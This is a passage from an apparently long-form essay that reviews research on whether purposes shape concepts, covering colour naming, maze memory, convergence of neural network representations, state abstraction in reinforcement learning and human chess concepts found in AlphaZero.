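So far the only purpose in the model is to be understood, which all speakers share. But speakers may also need to talk about some colours more than others. Suppose a language has two words for a strip of shades numbered from 0 to 100. A listener guesses the average shade that a word refers to, and the best boundary between the words minimises the average squared error. If people mention every shade equally often, the best boundary is at 50. If mentions fall steadily from a peak at 0 to none at 100, it is at about 38, which gives the shades people mention most a more precise word.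 Changing how often people mention each shade moves the boundary, but each word still covers an unbroken range because eyes determine which shades look alike.

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, argued that communicative needs have a large effect on colour naming. They found that people, from the Tsimane' of the Amazon to students in Boston, communicate more efficiently about warm colours than cool ones. Their explanation is that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) replies that the structure of human colour perception could by itself produce the advantage for warm colours. It still concludes that need influences colour words somewhat beyond what perception would predict.

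In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) inferred how often speakers of 130 languages need to refer to different colours. They assumed that each language's colour words are efficient for people with human eyes, then used the colours that speakers considered the best examples of each word to work out what needs would explain that vocabulary. The estimated demand for some regions of colour space was 30 times greater than for others. According to the University of Pennsylvania's account of the study, nearly all the languages emphasise reds and yellows, the colours of ripe fruit in primate diets, though cultures also differ in what they need to talk about.

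The method is close to circular, because it can treat any departure from predictions based on vision as a sign of need. Twomey and colleagues therefore tested it on the full range of colours that each word covers, which they hadn't used to infer the needs. They predicted these ranges better when they let needs differ between languages. Part of the variation in need was also related to where the speakers live and which plants and animals live there.

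Shared colour vision explains why colour categories are unbroken patches in broadly similar places, and differing needs help explain why their boundaries don't match exactly. The emphasis on warm colours is harder to attribute to either vision or needs. It seems to reflect a shared need, the kind the 2023 comment about telos relies on, but that need may not be independent of vision, since many biologists think primates evolved their colour vision partly to find ripe fruit.

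Wentworth's distinction between words and concepts also applies to these studies, because someone whose language has one word for green and blue can still see that grass and the sky are different colours.

### Obstacles in a maze

Purposes that last only a few seconds can also affect how people represent the world. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021; published in *Nature* in 2022), Mark Ho and colleagues had participants move through on-screen mazes and then tested their memory of the obstacles.

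The researchers theorize that people plan with a simplified version of the maze that balances the quality of the plan against the effort of keeping obstacles in mind. Suppose remembering an obstacle takes as much effort as one extra step. A wall that would force a six-step detour is worth remembering, but one that never gets in the way isn't, even if it is right beside the route. The theory predicts that people will remember the obstacles that affect their choice of route, even those far from the path they finally take.

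Participants' memories fitted this prediction. Ho and colleagues compared it with ten other possible influences, including features that catch the eye and simpler ways of searching for a route. Removing their own measure from the statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any of the others.

They also ran two control experiments to test whether people remembered obstacles only because they stood out or were close to the path. In one, 88 new participants looked at the same patterns without planning anything. In the other, 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a path that an earlier participant had taken, so they made the same movements without having to choose them. These groups' memories did not account for the original result, so the need to plan had an effect of its own.

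The experiment shows that purposes influence which details people keep, which few people on either side would deny. It doesn't show that purposes determine what people see, because a person has to notice an obstacle to know that it is irrelevant. Participants also didn't need a new concept for each maze. Someone heading for a different corner would have had reason to remember different walls, but would still have divided the maze into blocked and open squares.

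## Do networks trained for different objectives form the same representations?

People bring a lifetime of other purposes to any experiment, so giving them a new one for a few minutes tests only a small part of the telos argument. A neural network starts with no purposes. It is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them to improve some quantity, called the *training objective*. One network might learn to name the object in a photograph, another to fill in a missing patch of it, and a third to predict the next word of a text. The training objective is the nearest thing a network has to a telos, and the network's designers can choose it.

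A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called the input's *representation*. If goals determine concepts, networks trained for different objectives should represent the same things differently, but if Wentworth is right, their representations should have a lot in common.

### Comparing two networks

Researchers compare two networks' representations by checking which inputs each network represents similarly. Comparing them number by number would be meaningless, because one network may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, and the numbers are in no particular order.

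*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, considers all pairs of inputs at once. For each network, you subtract the average representation from every representation. You then calculate a similarity for each pair of inputs, usually by multiplying their two lists number by number and adding up the results. If K is the table of similarities for one network and L the table for the other, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

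where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. It is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other and 0 if they have nothing in common.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a measure that ignores everything except which inputs are closest to each other. If N(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in one network, and N′(i) is the set in the other, the score is the average of

|N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

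over all inputs. In other words, it is the proportion of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose three networks each represent six trees by a single number.

| Network | Oak | Lime | Birch | Larch | Pine | Yew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Networks A and B put the trees in the same order, and their CKA is 0.97. But the gaps between the trees differ slightly, which gives four of the six trees a new nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 their neighbour score is only 0.33. Network C keeps A's three pairs of neighbours but swaps the positions of two pairs, so A and C have a neighbour score of 1 but a CKA of only 0.27. Whether two networks represent things in the same way therefore depends on which kind of similarity the researcher cares about.

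### Shadows of one reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that networks trained for different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover more and more of the reality behind them. Work on the paper began in early 2023, when researchers knew that larger models were better at many different tasks but didn't know why (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Most earlier research on the similarity of representations had dealt only with vision.

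Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, objective and training data. They measured the models' mutual nearest neighbours on photographs of places and tested how well each model did on a standard set of other tasks. The models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did.

They then compared vision models with language models. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model, which can't take a photograph as input. The better a language model predicted text, the more a caption's neighbours in that model matched the picture's neighbours in the vision model.

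However, the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours for each item, a picture and its caption shared fewer than two. Two unrelated networks would share about one neighbour in a hundred, so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a difference that still needs explaining.

Their results also suggest that objectives matter. The vision models whose representations were most similar to those of the language models were versions of CLIP, which had been trained to match pictures with captions. After further training to classify pictures, their representations became less similar to those of the language models.

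To explain convergence, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised learner that has to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. If it does this as well as possible, the similarity it gives to observations a and b is

log [P(a,b) / P(a)P(b)],

plus a constant. Two things that turn up together four times as often as they would by chance get a similarity of log 4, for example. This depends only on how often events occur together, so a learner that sees the events and one that reads about them should end up with the same table of similarities.

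The proof requires every observation to preserve all the information about the event behind it, which neither pictures nor captions do. Huh and colleagues admit that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and found that longer, more detailed captions led to higher scores. The idealised account works quite well for colours. Researchers get roughly the arrangement that people perceive, whether they calculate similarities from which colours appear together in photographs or from which colour words appear in similar contexts.

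### Fewer representations for more tasks

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence in real networks. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Finally, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and this cause matters most to the telos argument.

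The fifteen ways to partition an oak, a lime, a yew and a larch illustrate this. If a network only has to identify conifers, any of the four partitions that never group a conifer with a flowering tree will work. If it also has to identify the tree that hides a house in January, only two of those partitions work. If it has to predict how hard the wood is as well, the only partition that works is the one that puts each tree in its own group.

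So extra tasks rule out alternative representations, but in this case the only one left groups nothing together, as in Wentworth's theorem about goals that arrive late. If networks lack room for every distinction, two networks trained on long but different lists of tasks could each have very few good representations and still have none in common.

Huh and colleagues largely accept this limit. They say their argument covers only systems that have to do well at many tasks, and that a system that predicts protein structure might share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. A system with a single purpose may be able to use shortcuts, or even effective representations "detached from reality". Despite its Platonic name, then, the hypothesis relies partly on goals. It predicts convergence when goals are broad, as Berke and colleagues' simulated animals would suggest, but not for a network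 with one narrow goal.

The argument from many tasks can be tested against brains, because a network that learns more tasks should become more like other general-purpose systems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies. Most measured how well a simple formula could predict a person's brain activity from a language model's representation of the same story or sentence. One study of 25 models found that training on many kinds of written instruction improved the predictions by 6% on average. Another also found an improvement, but a third found none once it compared models of the same size.

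The reviewers conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the hypothesis, which seems generous. One of their studies compared trained models with untrained ones that had representations of the same length. In that comparison, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, which suggests that some of the similarity between representations came from their length rather than from anything the models had learned.

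### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the same problem affects comparisons between networks. If two unrelated networks represent each of n pictures by d random numbers, their CKA is roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero. That is 0.1 when n is nine times d, and 0.5 when n equals d. Larger networks usually have longer representations, so their CKA can rise with size even if they have nothing in common.

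The neighbour score is much less vulnerable. With k neighbours per picture and n pictures, two networks share a proportion k/(n − 1) of their neighbours by chance, however long the representations are. For ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, that is just under 1%.

Depth can also inflate the reported similarity. Each layer of a network produces a representation, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144.

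Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that a photograph of a horse might go with a caption about a bridge. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data many times, including the search for the best layers, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if it is below the threshold. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how closely the similarity scores tracked the ability of the language model, as a correlation.

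| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one set of representations to fit the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The measures that compare the whole arrangement lost most of their trend, and corrected CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The neighbour score kept its trend. But when Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that is sensitive only to nearby inputs, they found no agreement between networks in the distances between neighbours. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. This follows from the Platonic hypothesis but claims less.

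*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) also gives a reason to distrust raw CKA scores. In its comparison of language models, untrained networks with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. Because training made the models less alike, the paper attributes much of their similarity to their shared design. It suggests that the models perceive their input in a similar way but reason about it differently, and compares this with mammals, whose early visual areas are much more alike than the areas that use vision to plan and move. That would be weak convergence, with a shared core in perception. But both scores may partly reflect the length of the representations, so the difference between them is hard to interpret.

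### Neighbours without distances

The corrected results seem to imply that networks agree about small neighbourhoods and disagree about the larger arrangement. But CKA differs from mutual nearest neighbours in two ways: it considers the whole arrangement, and it depends on exactly how similar things are, not just on which are nearest. To separate these differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances.

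For each network, the measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The score is the proportion of links that two networks share. The six trees need five links. Networks A and B share all five because they put the trees in the same order, while A and C share three.

On this measure all 204 pairs of vision and language models were more similar than chance would explain, and better models were again more alike. The scores ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbour scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. One link can connect at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so at least half the links in the "global" measure are links between nearest neighbours.

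The finding about distances is more informative. The researchers gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(length in one network / length in the other)| / τ),

after putting the two networks on a common scale. Here τ sets how much mismatch they tolerate. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for only 0.39. This cut the average neighbour score to 39% of its original value and the score for the whole arrangement to 35%. At τ = 0.01 both fell below 6%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the lengths of shared links typically differ by something like 15 to 20%.

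A stricter rule can only lower the scores, so some decline was inevitable. More importantly, the tendency for better models to be more alike also weakened as the researchers required closer agreement about distance. This held both for close neighbours and for the arrangement as a whole. They found the same pattern in models of video and text.

Agreement about neighbours would still support a good deal of shared learning. Two networks that learn that a yew is poisonous, and extend this to whatever is most like a yew, will make similar guesses if they give the yew the same neighbours, even if one places those neighbours slightly further away. But neighbours alone don't determine where a concept ends. Two networks could arrange all the trees identically and still draw different boundaries, with only one including the larch.

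### A shared checklist

What might produce the same neighbours at different distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that networks share something like a checklist of attributes. A yew is evergreen, poisonous and a conifer, whichever network processes a picture of it. In their model,

representation = Σ (weight × direction) + noise,

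where the sum runs over the attributes that the thing has. Only the checklist is the same for every network. The direction that stands for each attribute and the weight it receives depend on the network's design, its training data and its objective.

This resembles Blumson's solution to the problem of the ugly duckling, in which everyone has the same predicates but gives them different weights. If the model is right, the attributes come from the world, and the objective helps determine how much weight each one gets. The model would also explain why networks with the same objective are more alike, since they should give the attributes similar weights.

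To test it, Bangachev and colleagues took 30 sets of representations from models of text, pictures or both. For each set, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites every representation as a combination of a few features from a list of 16,384. Pairs of models usually had more neighbours in common after this rewriting, especially if one handled pictures and the other text. The features of different models also matched far better than they did when the researchers shuffled the data.

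They prefer this explanation to the one based on how often things occur together. A full table of co-occurrences would cover billions of items, while a model's representation typically has at most a few thousand numbers, and they know of no evidence that the table can be compressed that much. The table might also differ between pictures and text.

But the researchers fixed the length of the list in advance, at 32 features for a text model and 128 for an image model, so the number of attributes a thing has was partly their decision. They also acknowledge that different sparse autoencoders can divide the same representations into different features. The better match after rewriting is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but weaker evidence that what they share is a list of attributes determined by the world.

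The checklist also leaves some neighbours undetermined. Bangachev and colleagues prove that, if noise is low, two things are close in every network when they share enough attributes. But when several things share the same number of attributes with a yew, which one is nearest depends on how much weight the network gives each attribute. Suppose the checklist records only whether a tree is a conifer and whether its wood is hard. The yew then shares one attribute with the larch and one with the oak. A network that gives more weight to "conifer", as the botanist does, will put the yew next to the larch, and one that gives more weight to "hard", as the carpenter does, will put it next to the oak.

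### Sixty-four vision models

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models trained for three kinds of objective, to find out how much the objective matters. *Supervised* models learned to give pictures the labels people had assigned. *Self-supervised* models learned from pictures without labels, for instance by reconstructing missing parts or recognising two versions of the same picture. *Image-text* models learned to match pictures with written descriptions.

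Ciernik and colleagues tested the models on 23 collections of pictures, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. They calculated the CKA of all 2,016 pairs of models on each collection, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection were also the most alike on another. A high correlation between the two sets of scores means that the similarities are *consistent*. Two models can be consistent without being similar, as long as they are equally unlike each other on flowers and on aircraft.

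Across all pairs of collections, the average correlation was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The consistency of the similarities between models depended mainly on the training objective. Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, even to models of other kinds. Supervised models had the least consistent ones, particularly to image-text models. The network's design made little difference, and its size made less difference than the objective.

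The training objective also affected how similar the models were. Image-text models were the most alike, whatever their design. On a map that placed similar models close together, the image-text models formed one cluster and most of the self-supervised models formed another, but models of the same size or design did not cluster.

A defender of the telos argument can explain these results. Training a network to assign a fixed set of labels makes it more likely to keep the differences between those labels and neglect others. Two such networks may then agree on pictures that fit the labels but diverge on pictures that don't. Ciernik and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and think that self-supervised models handle more varied pictures because they aren't trained on a set of categories. They also mention that the results might instead reflect their choice of layer, since they took the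 self-supervised representations from a different sort of layer, which may be further from the network's final task.

Success at a task didn't always require similar representations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of things, many models did well even though their representations were not much alike. On collections of a single kind of thing, such as flowers, the models that did well all had similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that photographs of varied scenes give a network more clues to choose from. For example, a network could recognise a boat by its hull or by the water around it, but to tell two similar flowers apart it may have to use the same few details as every other network. This is what one would expect if the world limits the choice of concepts more tightly for some tasks than for others.

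A serious weakness of the study is that the models with different objectives had also learned from different pictures. Only image-text models were trained on the largest collections, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, was supervised. Ciernik and colleagues have some evidence that the objective matters more, since models trained on standard ImageNet had various objectives and their similarities did not become inconsistent as those of the ImageNet-21k models did. But they acknowledge that the influences of objective and training data overlap. A cleaner experiment would train networks of the same design on the same pictures and vary only the objective.

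Experiments with *stitching* suggest smaller differences between networks trained for different objectives. Researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple adapter and test whether the combination works. Huh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yamini Bansal and others, which used this method and found that self-supervised networks were closely compatible with supervised ones. But a successful stitch shows only that the first network provides the information the second needs in a form the adapter can use. The two networks could still organise that information differently, just as a botanist could tell a carpenter how hard each tree's wood is and still classify trees by their flowers.

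Almost all this research concerns networks that process images or text but don't act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly explored whether models that predict the effects of actions also converge. Differences in goals might affect these models' representations more, since different goals call for different actions.

### Pictures that people took

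Even if networks with different objectives do converge, they might do so because they learn from data that people made. People point cameras at things that interest them, put those things in the middle of the frame, and write captions about what they think is worth mentioning. Human purposes would then have shaped the data before training began. The 2023 comment about telos raised the same worry about systems shaped by human goals.

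In the example of the three fair bits, suppose that people care only about the first bit, so every photograph and every text reveals that bit and neither of the others. A vision model and a language model will then both represent the first bit and agree perfectly. But this agreement doesn't make the first bit any more natural than the second. An observer who collected their own data might have represented something else.

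Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try, deliberately or not, to build systems that reason like people. Researchers also prefer designs that suit the available computer chips. Either habit could make existing networks converge, even if very different ones are possible.

Some of the evidence fits this objection well. Ciernik and colleagues found that the similarities between models were much less consistent when they compared everyday photographs with medical scans or pictures of aircraft. Models that are alike on the photographs people usually take may therefore differ on unusual ones. Bangachev and colleagues found that models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. They attribute this to the amount of data, since more examples of a word let a model estimate its representation more accurately. But common words also name the things people most often want to talk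 about, so the objection predicts the same result.

A realist can reply that human interests select from structure that already exists in the world. A photographer chooses to photograph a horse, but doesn't decide whether animals with a horse's head also have hooves. A network that learns this pattern from photographs has learned something about horses as well as about photographers. The photographer's choices can explain why both kinds of model represent horses at all, but they explain less well why the models also represent horses as similar to donkeys.

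Data that depends less on ordinary human interests would make a better test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in their design, training tasks and form of input. Their representations were significantly aligned and became more alike as the models' performance improved. The paper concludes that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

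This is better evidence for the realist than captioned photographs, because nobody arranges the atoms in a molecule to make it easier to describe. But people still chose which substances to study and which quantities to predict. Many models of molecules and materials are trained to predict energies and the forces on atoms, so their training objectives overlap a good deal even if their designs differ. Much the same forces govern a drug molecule and a crystal, so both the world and the training objectives favour agreement. To separate these two influences, researchers would need models of the same molecules trained for purposes as different as the botanist's and the carpenter's.

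### Dogs, horses and poor light

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between networks can't settle what their representations are about. They also doubt whether it makes sense to assess a representation's content without reference to a task.

They start from a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose something in a person's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog, but a horse in poor light may also activate it. It could represent dogs, dogs or horses in poor light, or the pattern of light on the retina through which a dog affects the brain. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these it represents, and it gives no basis for calling the response to the horse a mistake.

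Ruth Millikan and others answered that content depends on function. The activity represents dogs because it has helped people, or their ancestors, to deal with dogs. Worley gives a similar explanation of how the voltage in his kettle comes to be about boiling. A network has no evolutionary history, but Landau and Keren follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning can also give an internal state a function. What the state represents then depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

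If this is right, two networks could have the same neighbours and still represent different things. Suppose one network uses an internal state to count dogs and another uses the matching state to warn people with allergies about fur. If every dog in the pictures has fur and nothing else does, comparing neighbours won't reveal the difference. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports the modest claim that networks trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures, but doesn't establish that they are converging on reality itself.

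They also cite Gröger and colleagues' results as a practical example of Fodor's problem, but those results concern chance similarity, which is a different problem. Chance similarity arises because researchers test long representations on a limited number of pictures, and they can correct for it by shuffling or by using more pictures. Fodor's problem would remain even with unlimited pictures and no chance similarity, because the dogs and the patterns of light would still occur together.

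A defender of convergence can accept the point about content without giving up much. On its modest reading, Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about statistical structure, and Landau and Keren allow that this reading avoids the larger claim about reality. Similarity scores can also rule out many possible differences in content, because they compare how two networks respond to the same inputs. If one network groups the dogs together and the other groups pictures by the time of day, their similarity score will be lower. Doubt remains about features that always occur together in the test pictures, such as dogs and fur, but adding a picture of a hairless dog or a fur coat would remove some of it.

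Networks with different objectives don't have to represent different things. If what an internal state represents depends on how the system uses it, two systems represent different things only where they use their states differently. A network that writes captions and one that steers a car both need to register a dog in the road, although for different reasons. The state that registers the dog could have the same function in both networks, and therefore the same content.

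## What a system trained for a single goal keeps and discards

Engineers often use *reinforcement learning* to train systems that choose actions, such as a system that steers a car. The system tries actions and receives a number, called a *reward*, after each one. Training adjusts the system so that it chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time.

If goals determine concepts, the effect should be clearest in a system with a single reward. Such a system should keep the distinctions that affect its reward and discard the rest.

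### When two states can be merged

A *state* is a detailed situation the system can be in, and a *state abstraction* is a rule for treating several states as one. How many states a system can merge depends on what the merged states must preserve.

*Bisimulation* is a strict rule for grouping states. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states belong to the same group if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot, which has to distinguish rooms by where the dishes are and how dirty they are but can ignore the wallpaper.

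A much looser rule merges all states that share a best action. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy of abstractions with bisimulation at the fine end and this rule at the coarse end.

A robot on six squares shows how far apart the two rules can be.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | A | B | C |
| **Bottom** | D | E | F |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. A charging strip runs down the right-hand column, and the robot earns a point for every move it begins on the strip. A and D are then bisimilar, because the row never affects what the robot earns. A and B are not bisimilar. The robot earns nothing immediately on either square, but moving right from B leads to the strip and moving right from A doesn't. The looser rule puts all six squares in one group, because moving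 right is a best move everywhere.

The groups change if someone moves the charger.

| Where the charger is | Groups under bisimulation | Groups that share a best move |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand column | AD, BE, CF | ABCDEF |
| Top row | ABC, DEF | ABCDEF |
| Top right corner only | A, B, C, D, E, F | ABC, DEF |

Which squares are bisimilar depends on the rewards as well as on how the world works. If no square earned a reward, all six would be bisimilar. Bisimulation groups the squares by column when the charger is on the right, and by row when it is along the top. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, knowing its column gives no information about its row, so these two sets of concepts are as unrelated as those of the agents who each had to predict a different fair bit.

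The looser rule sometimes allows more than one grouping for the same goal. With the charger in the corner, moving right and moving up are equally good from both D and E. The robot could therefore use the groups ABCDE and F instead of ABC and DEF, and two faultless robots with the same goal could divide the squares differently.

Coarse groups don't hurt the robot's performance until something changes. A robot whose only rule is "move right" can't predict how soon it will reach the charger, and it will fail if someone moves the strip to the left-hand column. A robot that distinguishes the columns can make a new plan. But if the strip moves to the top row, distinguishing the columns doesn't help.

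Real states hardly ever match exactly, so researchers also study approximate merging. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) sets limits on how much reward a system can lose by treating similar states as identical. More merging is also possible when situations are grouped only by the rewards that follow under one fixed way of behaving, as in *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The paper proves that these groups never have to be finer than those of bisimulation, and describes them as likely to be far coarser in practice.

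### Good enough models

A system that plans ahead needs a model of the results of its actions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that such a model has to predict correctly only what the planner will use.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *value function* assigns a number to each state, typically the total reward to expect from there. To judge a policy π with a value function v, the planner calculates, for each state s,

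T(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions that π might choose and the states they might lead to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same results in both.

Suppose tomorrow has a 50% chance of sun, 30% of cloud and 20% of rain. An ice-cream seller makes £100 on a sunny day, £50 on a cloudy one and nothing in the rain, so the expected takings are £65. A model that predicts 65% sun, 35% rain and no chance of cloud also gives £65. So does one that predicts 30% sun, 70% cloud and no chance of rain, as do a range of models in between. All of these models are as useful as the true probabilities to someone who sells only ice cream.

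Suppose the seller also has an umbrella stall, which makes £100 in the rain and nothing otherwise. The model has to forecast £20 for umbrellas, so it must put the chance of rain at 20%. Only the true probabilities then also give £65 for ice cream. A third forecast, of the two stalls' combined takings, would not restrict the probabilities further, because it is the sum of the other two.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or value functions never enlarges the set of adequate models, and enough of them leave only the true one. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the rewards are known. With m policies and k value functions, none of which is merely a combination of the others, the adequate models can differ from each other in at most

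S(SA − mk)

independent ways. For the robot on the grid, that is 6(24 − mk). If its policies between them try every move on every square, m is 4, each new value function lowers the limit by 24, and six of them bring it to zero. If the robot only ever moves right, m is 1 and each value function lowers the limit by just 6. However many value functions it uses, its model can remain completely wrong about moving up.

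This supports the realist, because every extra demand pushes the model towards the same representation. But the list of states still comes from outside, as in the theorems about general agents. A system with limited capacity also still has to compromise between demands.

Grimm and colleagues compared models trained to get the values right with models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, using simple tasks such as finding a way through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained for value generally led to better decisions, especially when the models had the least capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, also criticizes the usual methods because they may spend effort on parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. When capacity is scarce, then, a model built for a given purpose generally serves it better than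 one trained to be accurate about everything.

### Chess without human games

A robot on six squares needs hardly any concepts. Chess is much richer, and DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Given a position, its neural network predicts the game's result and assigns a probability to each possible move. A search procedure then uses these numbers to look ahead. The training doesn't reward AlphaZero for playing or reasoning like a person.

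McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with handwritten rules for judging positions, and added 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and pawn formations. For each concept, they looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal values that would predict it, using as few of those values as possible. They repeated this in every layer and at many stages of training, and checked the predictions on positions they had not used to find the weights. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

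The researchers could easily read many of the 209 concepts from the network's internal values, including some complicated ones, such as whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The score for Stockfish's overall judgement of a position rose above 0.75. Other concepts, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop, scored poorly in every layer, and a few scored close to zero throughout. There is no exact count of the concepts AlphaZero learned, because scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and McGrath and colleagues see no clear line above which a concept is definitely present.

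AlphaZero learned the concepts in a recognisable order during its million training steps. It mostly learned the importance of material (how much each side's pieces are worth) between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Many other concepts began to be readable around step 32,000, when king safety and the mobility of the pieces also began to affect its forecasts. Standard openings appeared between steps 25,000 and 60,000. By about step 128,000, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn from books.

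A second training run produced very similar results for the concepts, but different runs didn't always lead to the same moves. After the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four trained networks assigned about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two assigned nearly as much to another. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally. This resembles the robot's choice on squares D and E, where the goal doesn't determine which way to go.

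The network also seems to discard some concepts after using them. Threats and the difference in material were easiest to read in the early layers, and the scores fell sharply in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these are intermediate steps, which the network needs in order to work out something else. (It may instead keep them in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.)

The researchers used the internal values of AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's evaluations, then examined the positions with the largest errors. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search automatically looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation of a single position doesn't have to account for the capture, whereas AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through the exchange, so its network does. Both programs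 are built to win, but "a good position" means something slightly different in each because their evaluations have to account for different things.

### Concepts for grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only the human concepts they looked for. When they broke the network's internal values into components without specifying any concepts, they could explain some of the components but not most of those in the later layers. The network also may not use every concept that can be read from its values. The weighted sum might detect something that merely accompanies king safety in ordinary games.

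In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't yet know. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the network without human labels, using its training history to choose complex positions for this purpose. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

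This supports Wentworth's view that people can learn natural abstractions they have never paid attention to. But four players is a small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also searched only for simple concepts, those that correspond to a weighted sum of a few internal values. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, this method might well miss them.

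The preprint attributes some of the differences between AlphaZero and the grandmasters to their aims. AlphaZero's training rewards accurate evaluation of positions, whereas a grandmaster must also consider the clock and a particular opponent. A defender of the telos argument can therefore point to differences in purpose even between two players of the same game.

Chess is a better test of convergence than captioned photographs because AlphaZero trained on no human games. But people invented chess and decided what counts as winning. They also chose which concepts to look for, and McGrath and colleagues took their test positions from human games. AlphaZero shares both a world and a goal with human players, so we can't tell which of the two explains its agreement with them. King safety may be a good summary of a position for anyone who has to predict the rest of the game, as Wentworth would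 say. Or it may be useful to AlphaZero and to people because both play to avoid checkmate.

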